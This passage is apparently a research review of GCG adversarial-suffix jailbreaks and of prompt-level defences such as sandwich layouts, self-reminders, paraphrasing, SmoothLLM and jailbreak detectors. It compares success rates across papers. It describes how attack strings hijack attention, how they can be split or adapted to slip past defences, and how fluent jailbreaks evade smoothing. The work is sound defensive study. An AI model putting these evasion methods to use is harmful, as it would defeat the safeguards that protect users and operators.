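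Ben-Tov and colleagues found some causal evidence that attention from the chat tokens to the suffix helps the attack. When they rewarded this attention during optimisation, the share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain on Qwen2.5 was small, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the paper that identified the refusal direction, offers a possible explanation for why dominating the chat tokens should stop a refusal. Its experiment ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strong at the last token with no suffix or a random one, but with the adversarial suffix it was about as weak as for harmless requests. The eight attention heads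 (parallel units within a layer) that contributed most to refusal normally attended to the request, but under the adversarial suffix they attended mainly to the suffix. The paper cautions that this analysis covers only one model and one adversarial suffix.

### What happens when the dominance is suppressed

If hijacking drives the attack, weakening it should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by changing the model's computation while it processed each prompt:

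1. Take every attention link from the user's text to the chat tokens, in all layers and heads.
2. Select the 1% of links with the highest attention weights.
3. Multiply the contribution of each selected link by 0.1.

The method does not require the suffix's location, so it can run on any prompt. Each model had its own test set of 1,500 GCG prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline, so all three models start from the same success rate.

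| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 2.5 |

The paper's text gives the reduction as a factor of 2.5 to 10, but its table supports only 2.5 to 6.4. Performance in ordinary use fell slightly, with scores on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test dropping by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

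This is direct evidence about GCG and good support for the attention explanation. It is not evidence for a layout defence, because only the model's internal weighting changed, not the prompt. The suffixes also came from searches on the unprotected models, so the attack was not adapted to this change.

### Would a copy of the request after the string help?

None of these papers measured dominance in a sandwich layout, so the case for that layout is an inference. The attention weights within one head sum to 1, so extra tokens take weight from the ones already there.

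Suppose that in some head A attracts nine times as much weight as R, and ignore all other tokens. A's share is then 90%. The sandwich adds two copies of R. If each attracts as much weight as the original, the ratio becomes 9 to 3 and A's share falls to 75%. Verbatim repetition doubles both weights, so the ratio is 18 to 2 and A's share stays at 90%. If a stronger suffix makes the original ratio 99 to 1, the sandwich lowers A's share only from 99% to 97%. The sandwich would then have the least effect on the most universal suffixes, which an attacker would most want to reuse.

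The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the copies of R are unlikely to attract equal weight. The last copy might attract more, since it sits directly before the chat tokens, where A used to be. If so, the harmful request would be in a prominent place for the heads that normally respond to one. *Attention Slipping* (2025) gives this idea some indirect support. It found that two defences that alter the user's prompt, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter, worked to the extent that they restored attention to the unsafe request. Neither defence adds a copy of the request, though.

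In the sandwich, however, A can alter how the model represents the last copy of R, which it could not do to R in the original attack. This gives A a second route to the chat tokens, through that last copy. The blocking experiments cannot show how much this route matters, because their prompts had nothing between the suffix and the chat tokens.

The suppression test also suggests that a new layout may have only a modest effect. Even after the test cut the strongest links to a tenth of their size, 9–24% of the prompts still succeeded. In the example above, the sandwich reduces A's share by only a sixth against the weaker suffix, though that could be enough to cause a refusal if the model was already close to refusing.

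Prefix attacks make the prediction even less certain. *Beyond Suffixes* found that attention at most layers stayed on the request even when an optimised prefix succeeded, so more attention to the request does not guarantee a refusal.

Someone with an open-weight model could check most of this with little compute, because the dominance score takes one pass through the model and no generated reply. Running the same suffixes in the plain prompt and in a sandwich would show whether A's score falls and which copy of R gains. Comparing the replies would then show whether the change in scores is large enough to affect them.

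### One fragile string does not make robust strings rare

The evidence in this section bears only on whether a particular string, found on R A, stops working in a sandwich. A defender might want to make the stronger claim that few strings work in a sandwich at all, or that a search cannot find them. Shuffling a finished suffix, for example, shows that this suffix depends on its order, but not how many other suffixes would work.

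With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁶⁰ of them worked in a sandwich, about 10³⁰ would still work. Only running the search on the sandwich itself can show whether GCG could find one. A search on R A never measures the loss in any other layout, so the strings it returns are poor evidence of what is possible in those layouts.

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that new searches at other positions in the prompt also produce working strings. In a pilot with 50 requests, the usual suffix position never gave the lowest loss. They did not test prompts that repeat the request, but their result is a reason to doubt that moving the string away from the chat tokens would protect a model for long.

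## What happens when a finished attack meets a rearranged prompt?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the sandwich layout or verbatim repetition against GCG jailbreaks. The closest test of a sandwich used GCG for prompt injection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid an order in the data that four open models were reading, then ran GCG to find a suffix that made each model answer "Hacked". The attack succeeded 95.2% of the time with no defence and around 70% of the time against the best existing defence that needs no retraining. The comparison included a sandwich, so the attack succeeded against it at least about 70% of the time. But the attack was adaptive, because the attacker knew the prompt format, and the repeated instruction came from an honest user, so the result gives little idea of how a fixed jailbreak string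 would fare.

For jailbreaks, the closest evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. Some researchers have moved a finished attack string to the other side of the request, which directly tests one layout a defender might use. Others have placed a fixed safety notice before and after the user's text, which resembles a sandwich defence in layout but uses different text.

### Moving the string to the other side of the request

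In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan ran GCG on five open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 random requests from AdvBench. For each request, they searched for a string twice, once placing it after the request (R A) and once before it (A R). They then tried every finished string in both places. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 (full compliance) counted as a success.

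Eddoubi and colleagues treated moving the suffix in front of the request as an option for the attacker, but a defender creates the same arrangement by moving the request to the end. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Suffix, tested after the request | Suffix, success in either place | Prefix, tested before the request | Prefix, success in either place |
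|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 11% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 94% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 97% | 83% | 99% |

The prefix column shows what an attacker can achieve by running the search with the request last. Prefixes averaged 52% across the five models, compared with 56% for suffixes. They did better than suffixes on Qwen and worse on Mistral. The gaps on the other three models are small enough that they could be due to chance, with only 100 requests.

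It is much harder to tell how well a suffix works when the attacker found it on R A and the defender then moved it to the front. The paper reports how often these suffixes succeeded in their original position and how often they succeeded in at least one of the two positions, but not how often they succeeded after the move. On Llama 2, they worked on 40 requests at the end and on 41 in at least one position, so exactly one request was jailbroken only with the suffix in front. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 may also have been jailbroken with the suffix there.

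More generally, write p for the success rate in the original place and u for the rate in either place. The success rate after the move, q, must satisfy

u − p ≤ q ≤ u

The combined rate allows the missing numbers to be anywhere from 1% to 41% for Llama 2, 0% to 94% for Mistral, and 6% to 97% for Vicuna. These ranges cover both an almost perfect defence and a useless one. Eddoubi and colleagues must have had the missing numbers, because the combined rate depends on them. Publishing them would show whether moving the request stops a suffix on the model it was made for.

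The "either place" columns also overstate the danger to a defender, who chooses one layout and gives the attacker one try at it. Extra tries can matter even without an adversarial string. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model received each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. Every request got at least one answer with no refusal phrase, and half of the requests got at least one harmful answer even under the strictest of three scoring methods.

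Rearranging the prompt can make an individual attack string fail, but it can also make a failed string work. In one example from *Beyond Suffixes*, a string optimised to go before the request failed there but worked when moved to the end. In another, a suffix failed after the request but worked before it. In the second case, with the suffix in front, the model's response treated part of the string as a garbled formatting instruction and included a question about its meaning, followed by the harmful plan.

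An attacker who runs a new search can also split the string up. Jeong and colleagues spread its tokens over several places in and around the request, choosing places where inserted tokens drew the most attention from the chat tokens. On 50 requests, this raised GCG's success rate from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B and from 56% to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, but made no difference on Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5. A split string would be a particular problem for a sandwich, because the software has to copy the request and could include the adversarial tokens between its words in every copy.

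### When the move helps the attack

Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string on the four models it was not made for. In these tests, some of the ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and on Vicuna they favour the attacker.

Take the suffixes found on Llama 2. On Vicuna they succeeded on 73% of requests in at least one place, and 49 percentage points of that came from requests that gave way only when the string was in front. The suffixes must therefore have worked on 24% of requests at the end, and on at least 49% in front. Moving the request behind the string at least doubled the success rate. Suffixes from the other three models also did better in front:

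| Suffixes found on | Success on Vicuna, string at the end | Success on Vicuna, string in front |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 25% | 36–61% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15% | 37–52% |
| Mistral | 19% | 44–63% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 49–73% |

The strings may attack Vicuna better from the front, or they may do very little there and Vicuna simply answers the harmful request. Prefixes from the other four models, tested in front, succeeded on 48–54% of requests. It would be surprising if strings from four different models worked about equally well. The figures are also close to the 53.5% that Khachaturov and Mullins measured on Vicuna with no string. They used different requests and a different judge, so the match may be a coincidence. The *Beyond Suffixes* tables don't include results for requests without a string, which could settle the question.

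If the second explanation is right, a foreign suffix at the end mostly confused Vicuna, and the move made the request clear again. A sandwich also ends with a clean copy of the request, so on a model with weak safety training it could produce more harmful answers than leaving the prompt alone.

The results for the other models are less worrying. Moving suffixes made on other models to the front raised their success by 6–15 points on Mistral and 2–8 points on DeepSeek LLM. Qwen and Llama 2 resisted almost every suffix from another model in both positions, so moving the suffix could make little difference.

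All five models date from 2023 or 2024. None of the prompts contained the request twice, so the experiment gives no way to estimate how much the extra copies in a sandwich would help.

### Attention in successful prefix attacks

The attention-hijacking explanation predicts that a sandwich could help by drawing the model's attention back to the request, but the prefix attacks in *Beyond Suffixes* suggest that this may not be reliable. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of GCG's target phrase gave to each part of the prompt, averaged over the tokens in that part. In successful suffix attacks, the later layers attended more to the string than to the request, whereas in successful prefix attacks, most layers attended more to the request. They report the same trend across the models they tested.

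A prefix can change how the model represents the request, so later layers may pick up the prefix's effect just by attending to the request. Earlier layers paid more attention to the prefix, which fits this explanation, but Eddoubi and colleagues did not test it. They suggest combining attention measurements with other measures, such as the refusal direction.

The last copy of the request in a sandwich also follows the string, so a defender who saw attention return to that copy might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed. This measure of attention differs from Ben-Tov and colleagues' dominance score, so both results can be true.

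### Safety notices around the user's text

A self-reminder is a fixed safety notice that the software adds to every prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) credits it to Xie and colleagues in 2023 and still uses it as a comparison for newer defences. The version it prints has text before and after the user's prompt. The opening notice tells the model to be responsible, avoid harmful or misleading content, and answer the following query responsibly. The closing notice repeats most of this after the word "Remember".

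If N stands for a notice, a self-reminder has the layout N (R A) N. The closing notice is 15 words long, so it separates the string from the chat tokens by at least as much as the ten-token request in the earlier example. It also avoids the main practical problem with a sandwich, because the software does not need to find the request. But the notice tells the model to behave safely, which a copy of the request does not, so if a self-reminder stops an attack, the reason could be its position or its instructions.

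In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested self-reminders and several other added texts against GCG, using 100 AdvBench requests. They describe the self-reminder as a change to the system prompt, so it may not surround the user's text exactly as above. They first tested attack strings found on the undefended model, then repeated the attack with the defence in place.

| Added text | Llama-2-7B, fixed attack | Llama-2-7B, adaptive attack | Mistral-7B v0.2, fixed attack | Mistral-7B v0.2, adaptive attack |
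|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | – | 99% | – |
| Self-reminder | 4% | 21% | 51% | 61% |
| Goal prioritisation | 2% | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| RPO | 19% | 92% | – | – |
| Default system prompt | – | – | 30% | 85% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 4% | 12% | 2% | 39% |

Goal prioritisation adds an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) appends a defensive string found by a gradient search. Defensive Prompt Patch, Xiong and colleagues' own method, appends a readable sentence that a genetic algorithm selected to make the model refuse jailbreaks while still answering ordinary questions.

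The self-reminder stopped nearly all the fixed strings on Llama 2 but only about half of them on Mistral, which was far easier to attack to begin with. It also lowered Llama 2's win rate against a reference model on ordinary questions from 81% to 65%, while Mistral's fell by less than two percentage points. Goal prioritisation looks better in the table, but it cut the win rate much further, to 34% on Llama 2 and 57% on Mistral.

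RPO did worst against an attacker who could adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar failures on HarmBench requests, with success rates of 96% for a gradient-based attack and 98% for one that used reinforcement learning. Jeong and colleagues tested RPO against their own attack on Llama 2 and found that it removed the advantage of spreading the tokens out, with success rates of 30% for a spread string and 32% for an ordinary suffix. Their searches could continue after the defence blocked an attempt, so these figures fall between a fixed and an adaptive test.

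### Is it the wording or the position?

One experiment by Xiong and colleagues comes close to separating the two. On Llama 2, they optimised three patches to go before the user's text and three to go after it. A patch in front leaves the adversarial suffix directly before the chat tokens, where GCG placed it during the search, while a patch at the end separates the suffix from those tokens.

| Position of the patch | Fixed GCG attack | Adaptive GCG attack | Win rate on ordinary questions |
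|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's text | 13% | 57% | 73% |
| After the user's text | 6% | 15% | 76% |

These are averages over the three patches in each position. With no patch, the fixed attack succeeded 55% of the time. Patches at the end did better on every measure, and the difference was largest against the adaptive attack. This somewhat supports putting a copy of the request after the string, as a sandwich does.

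But the patches in front also worked well against fixed strings, even though they left each string next to the chat tokens, where the position explanation implies it should have kept working. Either the safety effect of the wording was strong enough by itself, or a GCG suffix depends on the text before it more than that explanation implies. If the suffix does depend on that text, verbatim repetition might do better than expected, because it puts an extra copy of the prompt before the second string. But that copy also contains the adversarial string, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

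The best patch for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." This wording is more encouraging for a sandwich, because it contains no safety instruction and points the model back to the user's question, much as a copy of the question would. It still cut the fixed attack's success rate to 4%, the same as the self-reminder. This suggests that a model with strong safety training may refuse once some ordinary text separates the string from the chat tokens. But the algorithm chose that sentence because it worked against jailbreaks, so a random sentence or a copy of the request might do much worse.

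On Mistral, the best patch was more explicit. It told the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query had to do with "defective components", an odd phrase that the search produced by itself. Mistral refuses less readily than Llama 2, so it probably needs to be told to refuse. A sandwich is therefore less promising on such a model, since a copy of the request contains no such instruction.

### Fluent jailbreaks and later models

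Many jailbreaks use ordinary language, so they have no single string of gibberish to displace. PAIR and TAP have a second language model write and revise the jailbreak. AutoDAN evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm. Xiong and colleagues found that self-reminders worked against all three on Llama 2, where PAIR and TAP were already weak. On Mistral, self-reminders cut the success rate of PAIR from 100% to 42% and of TAP from 100% to 26%, but of AutoDAN only from 97% to 88%. When the attacks could adapt, all three reached 100% on Mistral.

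*All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which introduces a method for rewriting harmful requests in natural language, reports smaller benefits:

| Attack | Without self-reminder | With self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| PAIR | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| The paper's own method | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The paper's explanation is that the distinctive wording of handwritten jailbreaks makes it easy for the reminder to take effect. A rewritten request looks more like an ordinary question. If so, a reminder helps most when the model can already tell that something is wrong. It is unclear whether a GCG string belongs with the handwritten jailbreaks or the rewritten requests, because the gibberish is conspicuous but GCG has optimised it to suppress refusal.

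Self-reminders have looked weaker on newer models. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) tested them on two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek's R1 and reported two harm rates for each attack.

| Model and attack | No defence | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B, GCG | 38.6% / 59.1% | 25.0% / 52.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B, GCG | 63.6% / 75.0% | 45.5% / 52.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, PAIR | 47.7% / 86.4% | 29.5% / 77.3% |
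| R1-Llama-8B, PAIR | 56.8% / 90.9% | 43.2% / 86.4% |

GCG became less effective on both models, but it still succeeded far more often than the 4% that Xiong and colleagues measured on Llama 2. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests a test set of about 44 requests. If so, the smallest GCG reduction, from 59.1% to 52.3%, amounts to three requests and could easily be chance. For Mousetrap, another jailbreak in the same test, both harm rates on R1-Llama-8B were higher with the self-reminder, rising from 29.5% to 40.9% on one measure and from 86.4% to 88.6% on the other.

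## Do rewording and random edits disrupt attacks more reliably?

Safety notices and new layouts leave every token of the adversarial string intact. Other defences change the tokens by rewording the prompt, splitting its words differently or scrambling some of its characters, which should disrupt the attack more if a GCG string works only as an exact sequence. Researchers have tested these defences far more often, usually against GCG jailbreaks. Because these defences edit the prompt, the tests are only indirect evidence about the sandwich layout and verbatim repetition.

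### Rewriting the whole prompt

Paraphrasing uses a second language model to reword the user's prompt, and the main model receives only the reworded version. Ideally, the rewording keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but does not reproduce a string of gibberish.

In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested rewording by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompts. The attack used 20-token GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered, judged using a list of refusal phrases.

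| Model | No suffix | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca because Alpaca answers almost any harmful request even without a suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

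Rewording prompts with GPT-3.5 lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Some of this loss was probably because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

The same paper tested whether an attacker could get an adversarial string through the rewriter. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the rewriter, GCG found an input that made it output a 10-token adversarial string exactly. This required access to the rewriter's weights, and the paper gives no success rate for a complete attack built this way. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) found that paraphrasing stopped nearly all fixed GCG suffixes but failed most of the time against an attacker who knew about the defence.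 However, the only forbidden output in this test was the word "purple".

A rewriter can also preserve part of an attack by accident. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used Vicuna-13B to paraphrase 100 GCG prompts. Vicuna removed the suffix from only 17 of them. In the other 83, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, most often to answer in a certain format or as computer code.

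Ji and colleagues tested these readings by showing people a reply to one of two GCG prompts, along with paraphrases of both. People picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A GCG suffix therefore seems to carry some meaning for the model, and rewording can keep that meaning while replacing the tokens. Even so, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 100% to 12–20% in the same paper.

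### Splitting the words differently

Retokenisation is milder and leaves the text unchanged. A tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging shorter pieces according to fixed rules. The defence randomly skips some of these merges, so a word like "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing".

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* got its best results from retokenising when it skipped 40% of the merges. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. It rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon-7B, but Falcon answered over 70% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Retokenising also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, which suggests that unusual token splits can weaken refusal. The win rate on ordinary questions fell from 54% to 48% on Vicuna and from 53% to 49% on Guanaco.

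For an adaptive test, the paper used strings of single characters separated by spaces, which leave almost nothing to split. These strings succeeded against the defence 11% of the time on Vicuna, no better than a request with no string, and 50% of the time on Guanaco. But the search used the normal tokenizer and never optimised a string to survive random splits, so the result does not rule out a stronger attack.

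Half of the attacks still worked on Vicuna and Guanaco even though many of the tokens the model received differed from the original ones. This is evidence against the idea that a string works only as an exact token sequence. The suffixes may have been unusually robust because the search had fitted them to two models at once.

### Random edits and a majority vote

Changing the characters did far more damage in the tests by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*. They altered 5–20% of the characters in finished GCG suffixes, and at nearly every level the success rate fell by at least half. At 10% it fell below 1% for some kinds of edit. Their defence, SmoothLLM, uses this fragility without having to know where the suffix is:

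1. Make N copies of the full prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random. The software can insert extra characters, swap scattered ones for others, or overwrite one continuous patch.
3. Have the model answer every copy.
4. Label each answer as jailbroken or safe, and take a majority vote.
5. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

A vote can make a fairly good defence much better. Suppose there are nine copies, and each independently produces a harmful answer with probability p. The attack wins if at least five do, which has probability

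P = Σ C(9, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, with the sum taken over i = 5 to 9

C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of nine. If p is 0.2, the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. If p is 0.6, it succeeds about 73% of the time, so the vote helps the attacker. Voting helps the defender only while the attacker cannot push the success rate per copy above one half.

An average success rate can also be misleading. If 20% of all edited copies produce harmful answers, each attack prompt might work on a fifth of its copies, in which case voting would stop nearly all the attacks. But one prompt in five might instead work on every copy, and voting would leave the success rate at 20%.

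Robey and colleagues calculate how well SmoothLLM should work if a suffix fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Swapping 5% of the prompt changes about eight characters, of which four or five are usually in the suffix. If two changes are enough to break the suffix, about 99% of copies are safe. If it takes five, about half are safe, and if it takes eight, only about 1% are. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker doesn't find a suffix that tolerates a few more changes. The defender can edit more characters, but this also damages ordinary prompts.

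Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates dropped below 1%. Even two copies helped, because an attack then succeeds only if both produce harmful answers. At q = 10%, two copies cut the rates to 14–40% on Vicuna and 3–11% on Llama 2, depending on the kind of edit.

When the edits were heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some judges count that reply as a jailbreak, so in these figures heavier editing sometimes appeared to make the defence worse when there were few copies.

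The defence also needs N model calls per prompt and lowers accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters changed lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues suggest using the copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt, which they say restores accuracy on instruction-following. As printed, though, their rule would answer the original prompt whenever the copies look safe, which would return the jailbroken answer to a GCG attack. They report that this variant still stops GCG, so the printed rule is probably a mistake.

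The paper's adaptive test is weaker than it sounds because it optimised the attack against a substitute for SmoothLLM. GCG cannot compute gradients through SmoothLLM's random character edits and vote, so Robey and colleagues attacked a version that smooths over tokens, then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings, which could mean that SmoothLLM is hard to attack or that the substitute was a poor approximation of it.

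### Edits that keep the meaning

Random characters make even harmless prompts harder to read. Semantic smoothing, which Ji and colleagues propose, keeps the copies and the vote but has a language model make the changes. The seven possible changes are correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing words with synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the prompt in Markdown. A small trained network chooses which to apply to each prompt. It tends to summarise or reformat jailbreaks, and to correct the spelling or change the tense of harmless prompts.

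Ji and colleagues tested fixed attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The win rate in the table is the share of ordinary questions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

| Defence | GCG on Vicuna-13B | GCG on Llama-2-7B | Win rate, Vicuna-13B | Win rate, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Paraphrasing by a second model | 20% | 10% | 72% | 80% |
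| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 0% | 59% | 68% |
| Smoothing by spelling correction only | 14% | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Smoothing by summary only | 4% | 0% | 63% | 74% |
| Smoothing with a learned choice | 2% | 0% | 84% | 82% |

The swap version of SmoothLLM stopped every GCG attack, but performance on ordinary questions fell much more. Semantic smoothing was nearly as effective and did less harm, but it still lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a stricter test of following instructions from 44.7% to 31.1%.

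The comparison somewhat favours the learned version, because Ji and colleagues trained the network on GCG and PAIR jailbreaks and on harmless prompts from the same instruction-following test. They trained and tested on different prompts, but a new kind of attack might succeed more often. AutoDAN, which was not in the training data, still succeeded 26% of the time on Vicuna.

Ji and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by running PAIR and AutoDAN directly against each defended model. On Vicuna, semantic smoothing cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. On Llama 2, the rates with smoothing were 2% and 18%. The study did not include an adaptive GCG attack, so the 0–2% in the table applies only to fixed strings.

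### Retests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 give a less favourable picture of SmoothLLM than the early results did. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison on three open models. Each cell shows the result without SmoothLLM, then with it.

| Model | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN-Turbo | AlpacaEval score on ordinary questions |
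|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 80% → 4% | 89% → 68% | 75% → 52% | 61.5 → 27.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3% → 0% | 90% → 0% | 31% → 24% | 53.2 → 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% → 12% | 85% → 72% | 60% → 53% | 68.7 → 17.2 |

Random search optimises a suffix by trial and error, without gradients. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM reduced this attack's success rate almost to zero. Lin and colleagues reproduced that result on Llama 2 but not on the other two models. AutoDAN-Turbo writes fluent jailbreaks and learns new strategies as it goes, and SmoothLLM reduced its success only modestly. SmoothLLM still worked well against GCG on Vicuna, but on Qwen it stopped only about a third of the GCG attacks that had succeeded without it.

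The damage to ordinary answers was also far greater than in the original paper. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse side effects on Qwen2.5-72B. SmoothLLM kept the success rate of every kind of attack to 1.5% or less, but it refused 95–98% of harmless requests and took about 14 times as long as the undefended model. Refusing almost everything would by itself produce a low attack success rate. The side effects reported in the two 2026 papers and the original differ so much that the papers probably used different settings or implementations, so none of the figures is a reliable estimate for a new deployment.

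Fluent jailbreaks are a more basic problem because they contain no gibberish to break. A few wrong characters seldom change what such a prompt means, and a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve its meaning. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, describe a fluent jailbreak that approaches a harmful request through its harmless opposite. On undefended Gemma-2-9B, it succeeded on 48–58% of requests across three collections, compared with 18–30% for GCG. They also tested seven existing defences against it and concluded that more effective ones were needed.

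### Using the disruption as an alarm

A defence can disturb the prompt only to learn whether it is an attack. Lin and colleagues expect a disturbed jailbreak to fall back to the refusal that the attacker had worked to avoid, whereas a disturbed harmless prompt should still get an answer. Their software tests for this as follows:

1. Choose a token, either the last one in the prompt or a random one, and take its embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model.
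2. Shift the vector in steps towards one of a few "anchor" vectors, which earlier trials had found especially likely to trigger refusals.
3. Run the model after each shift and look for a refusal.
4. If no anchor produces one, try random shifts until a fixed budget runs out.
5. Reject the prompt if any attempt led to a refusal. Otherwise, answer it undisturbed.

A single refusal is enough to block a prompt here, which makes the test much stricter than a majority vote. In the earlier example with nine copies and p = 0.6, the attack gets through a majority vote 73% of the time, but only about 1% of the time under this rule, because all nine copies must comply. The rule can also block many harmless prompts. If disturbing a harmless prompt causes a refusal 5% of the time, nine attempts would block it 37% of the time.

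The method therefore depends on harmless prompts almost never triggering a refusal. Lin and colleagues found false alarms on 0–2% of prompts from two general collections. Neither collection focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which seem the most likely to cause false alarms.

The detector caught 99–100% of successful GCG prompts on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which is direct evidence that it works against fixed GCG attacks. It caught only 52–68% of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts. The detector needs access to the model's embeddings, so for closed models Lin and colleagues searched on an open model, converted the shifted vectors to the nearest words, and sent the edited prompts to the target. This caught 71% of PAIR prompts on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5, but they report no GCG result for either model.

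The defence could also be slow. The software usually detects an attack within a few attempts, with averages between 3 and 18 on the three open models. A harmless prompt doesn't trigger a refusal, so the software must make every allowed attempt before answering. With a limit of 50 attempts, where detection reached about 90%, each harmless prompt would need up to 50 extra runs of the model, although each run could stop once the start of the reply was clear.

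Lin and colleagues also let PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to the detector. PAIR succeeded 0–4% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 17–33%, up from 10–29% with fixed prompts. Lin and colleagues ran no adaptive GCG attack, which is an important gap because someone with the model's weights could search for a string that keeps working when its embeddings shift.

The same kind of test could use a rearranged prompt as the disturbance. The software could send both the original prompt and a sandwich version, and reject the prompt if the model refused either one. The sandwich version then wouldn't need to produce a good answer, but neither 2026 paper tried this.

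Yin and colleagues' DoubtProbe looks for damage to the request instead of a refusal. One model breaks the prompt into labelled pieces of content, a second rebuilds the prompt from those pieces without seeing the original, and a third compares the two versions. If important content is missing or changed, DoubtProbe blocks the prompt. SPIN's copying test is similar, but it compares exact text instead of content and structure. DoubtProbe also checks the original prompt separately for harmful intent, and either check can block it.

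Yin and colleagues also tested the two checks separately on Qwen2.5-72B. The attack columns give success rates, and the last column gives the share of harmless requests refused. The optimised attacks are two sets of GCG prompts, a random-search attack, and a method that optimises against refusals. DAN is a family of handwritten role-play prompts, and CodeAttack hides requests in code.

| Version | Optimised attacks | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
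|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.3% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Rebuilding check only | 3.8% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Harmful-intent check only | 1.5% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| Both | 0.0% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

The rebuilding check was most useful against CodeAttack. Against optimised attacks, asking a model whether the prompt was harmful worked slightly better. DoubtProbe, which combines the two checks, stopped every GCG prompt, but only about 7 in 100 had succeeded on the undefended model. Random search succeeded 83% of the time and accounts for most of the 26.3% average success rate.

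The two checks run while the main model writes its answer, so DoubtProbe added only about 5% to the response time. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen, GCG's success fell from 9% to 1%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 2–7%.

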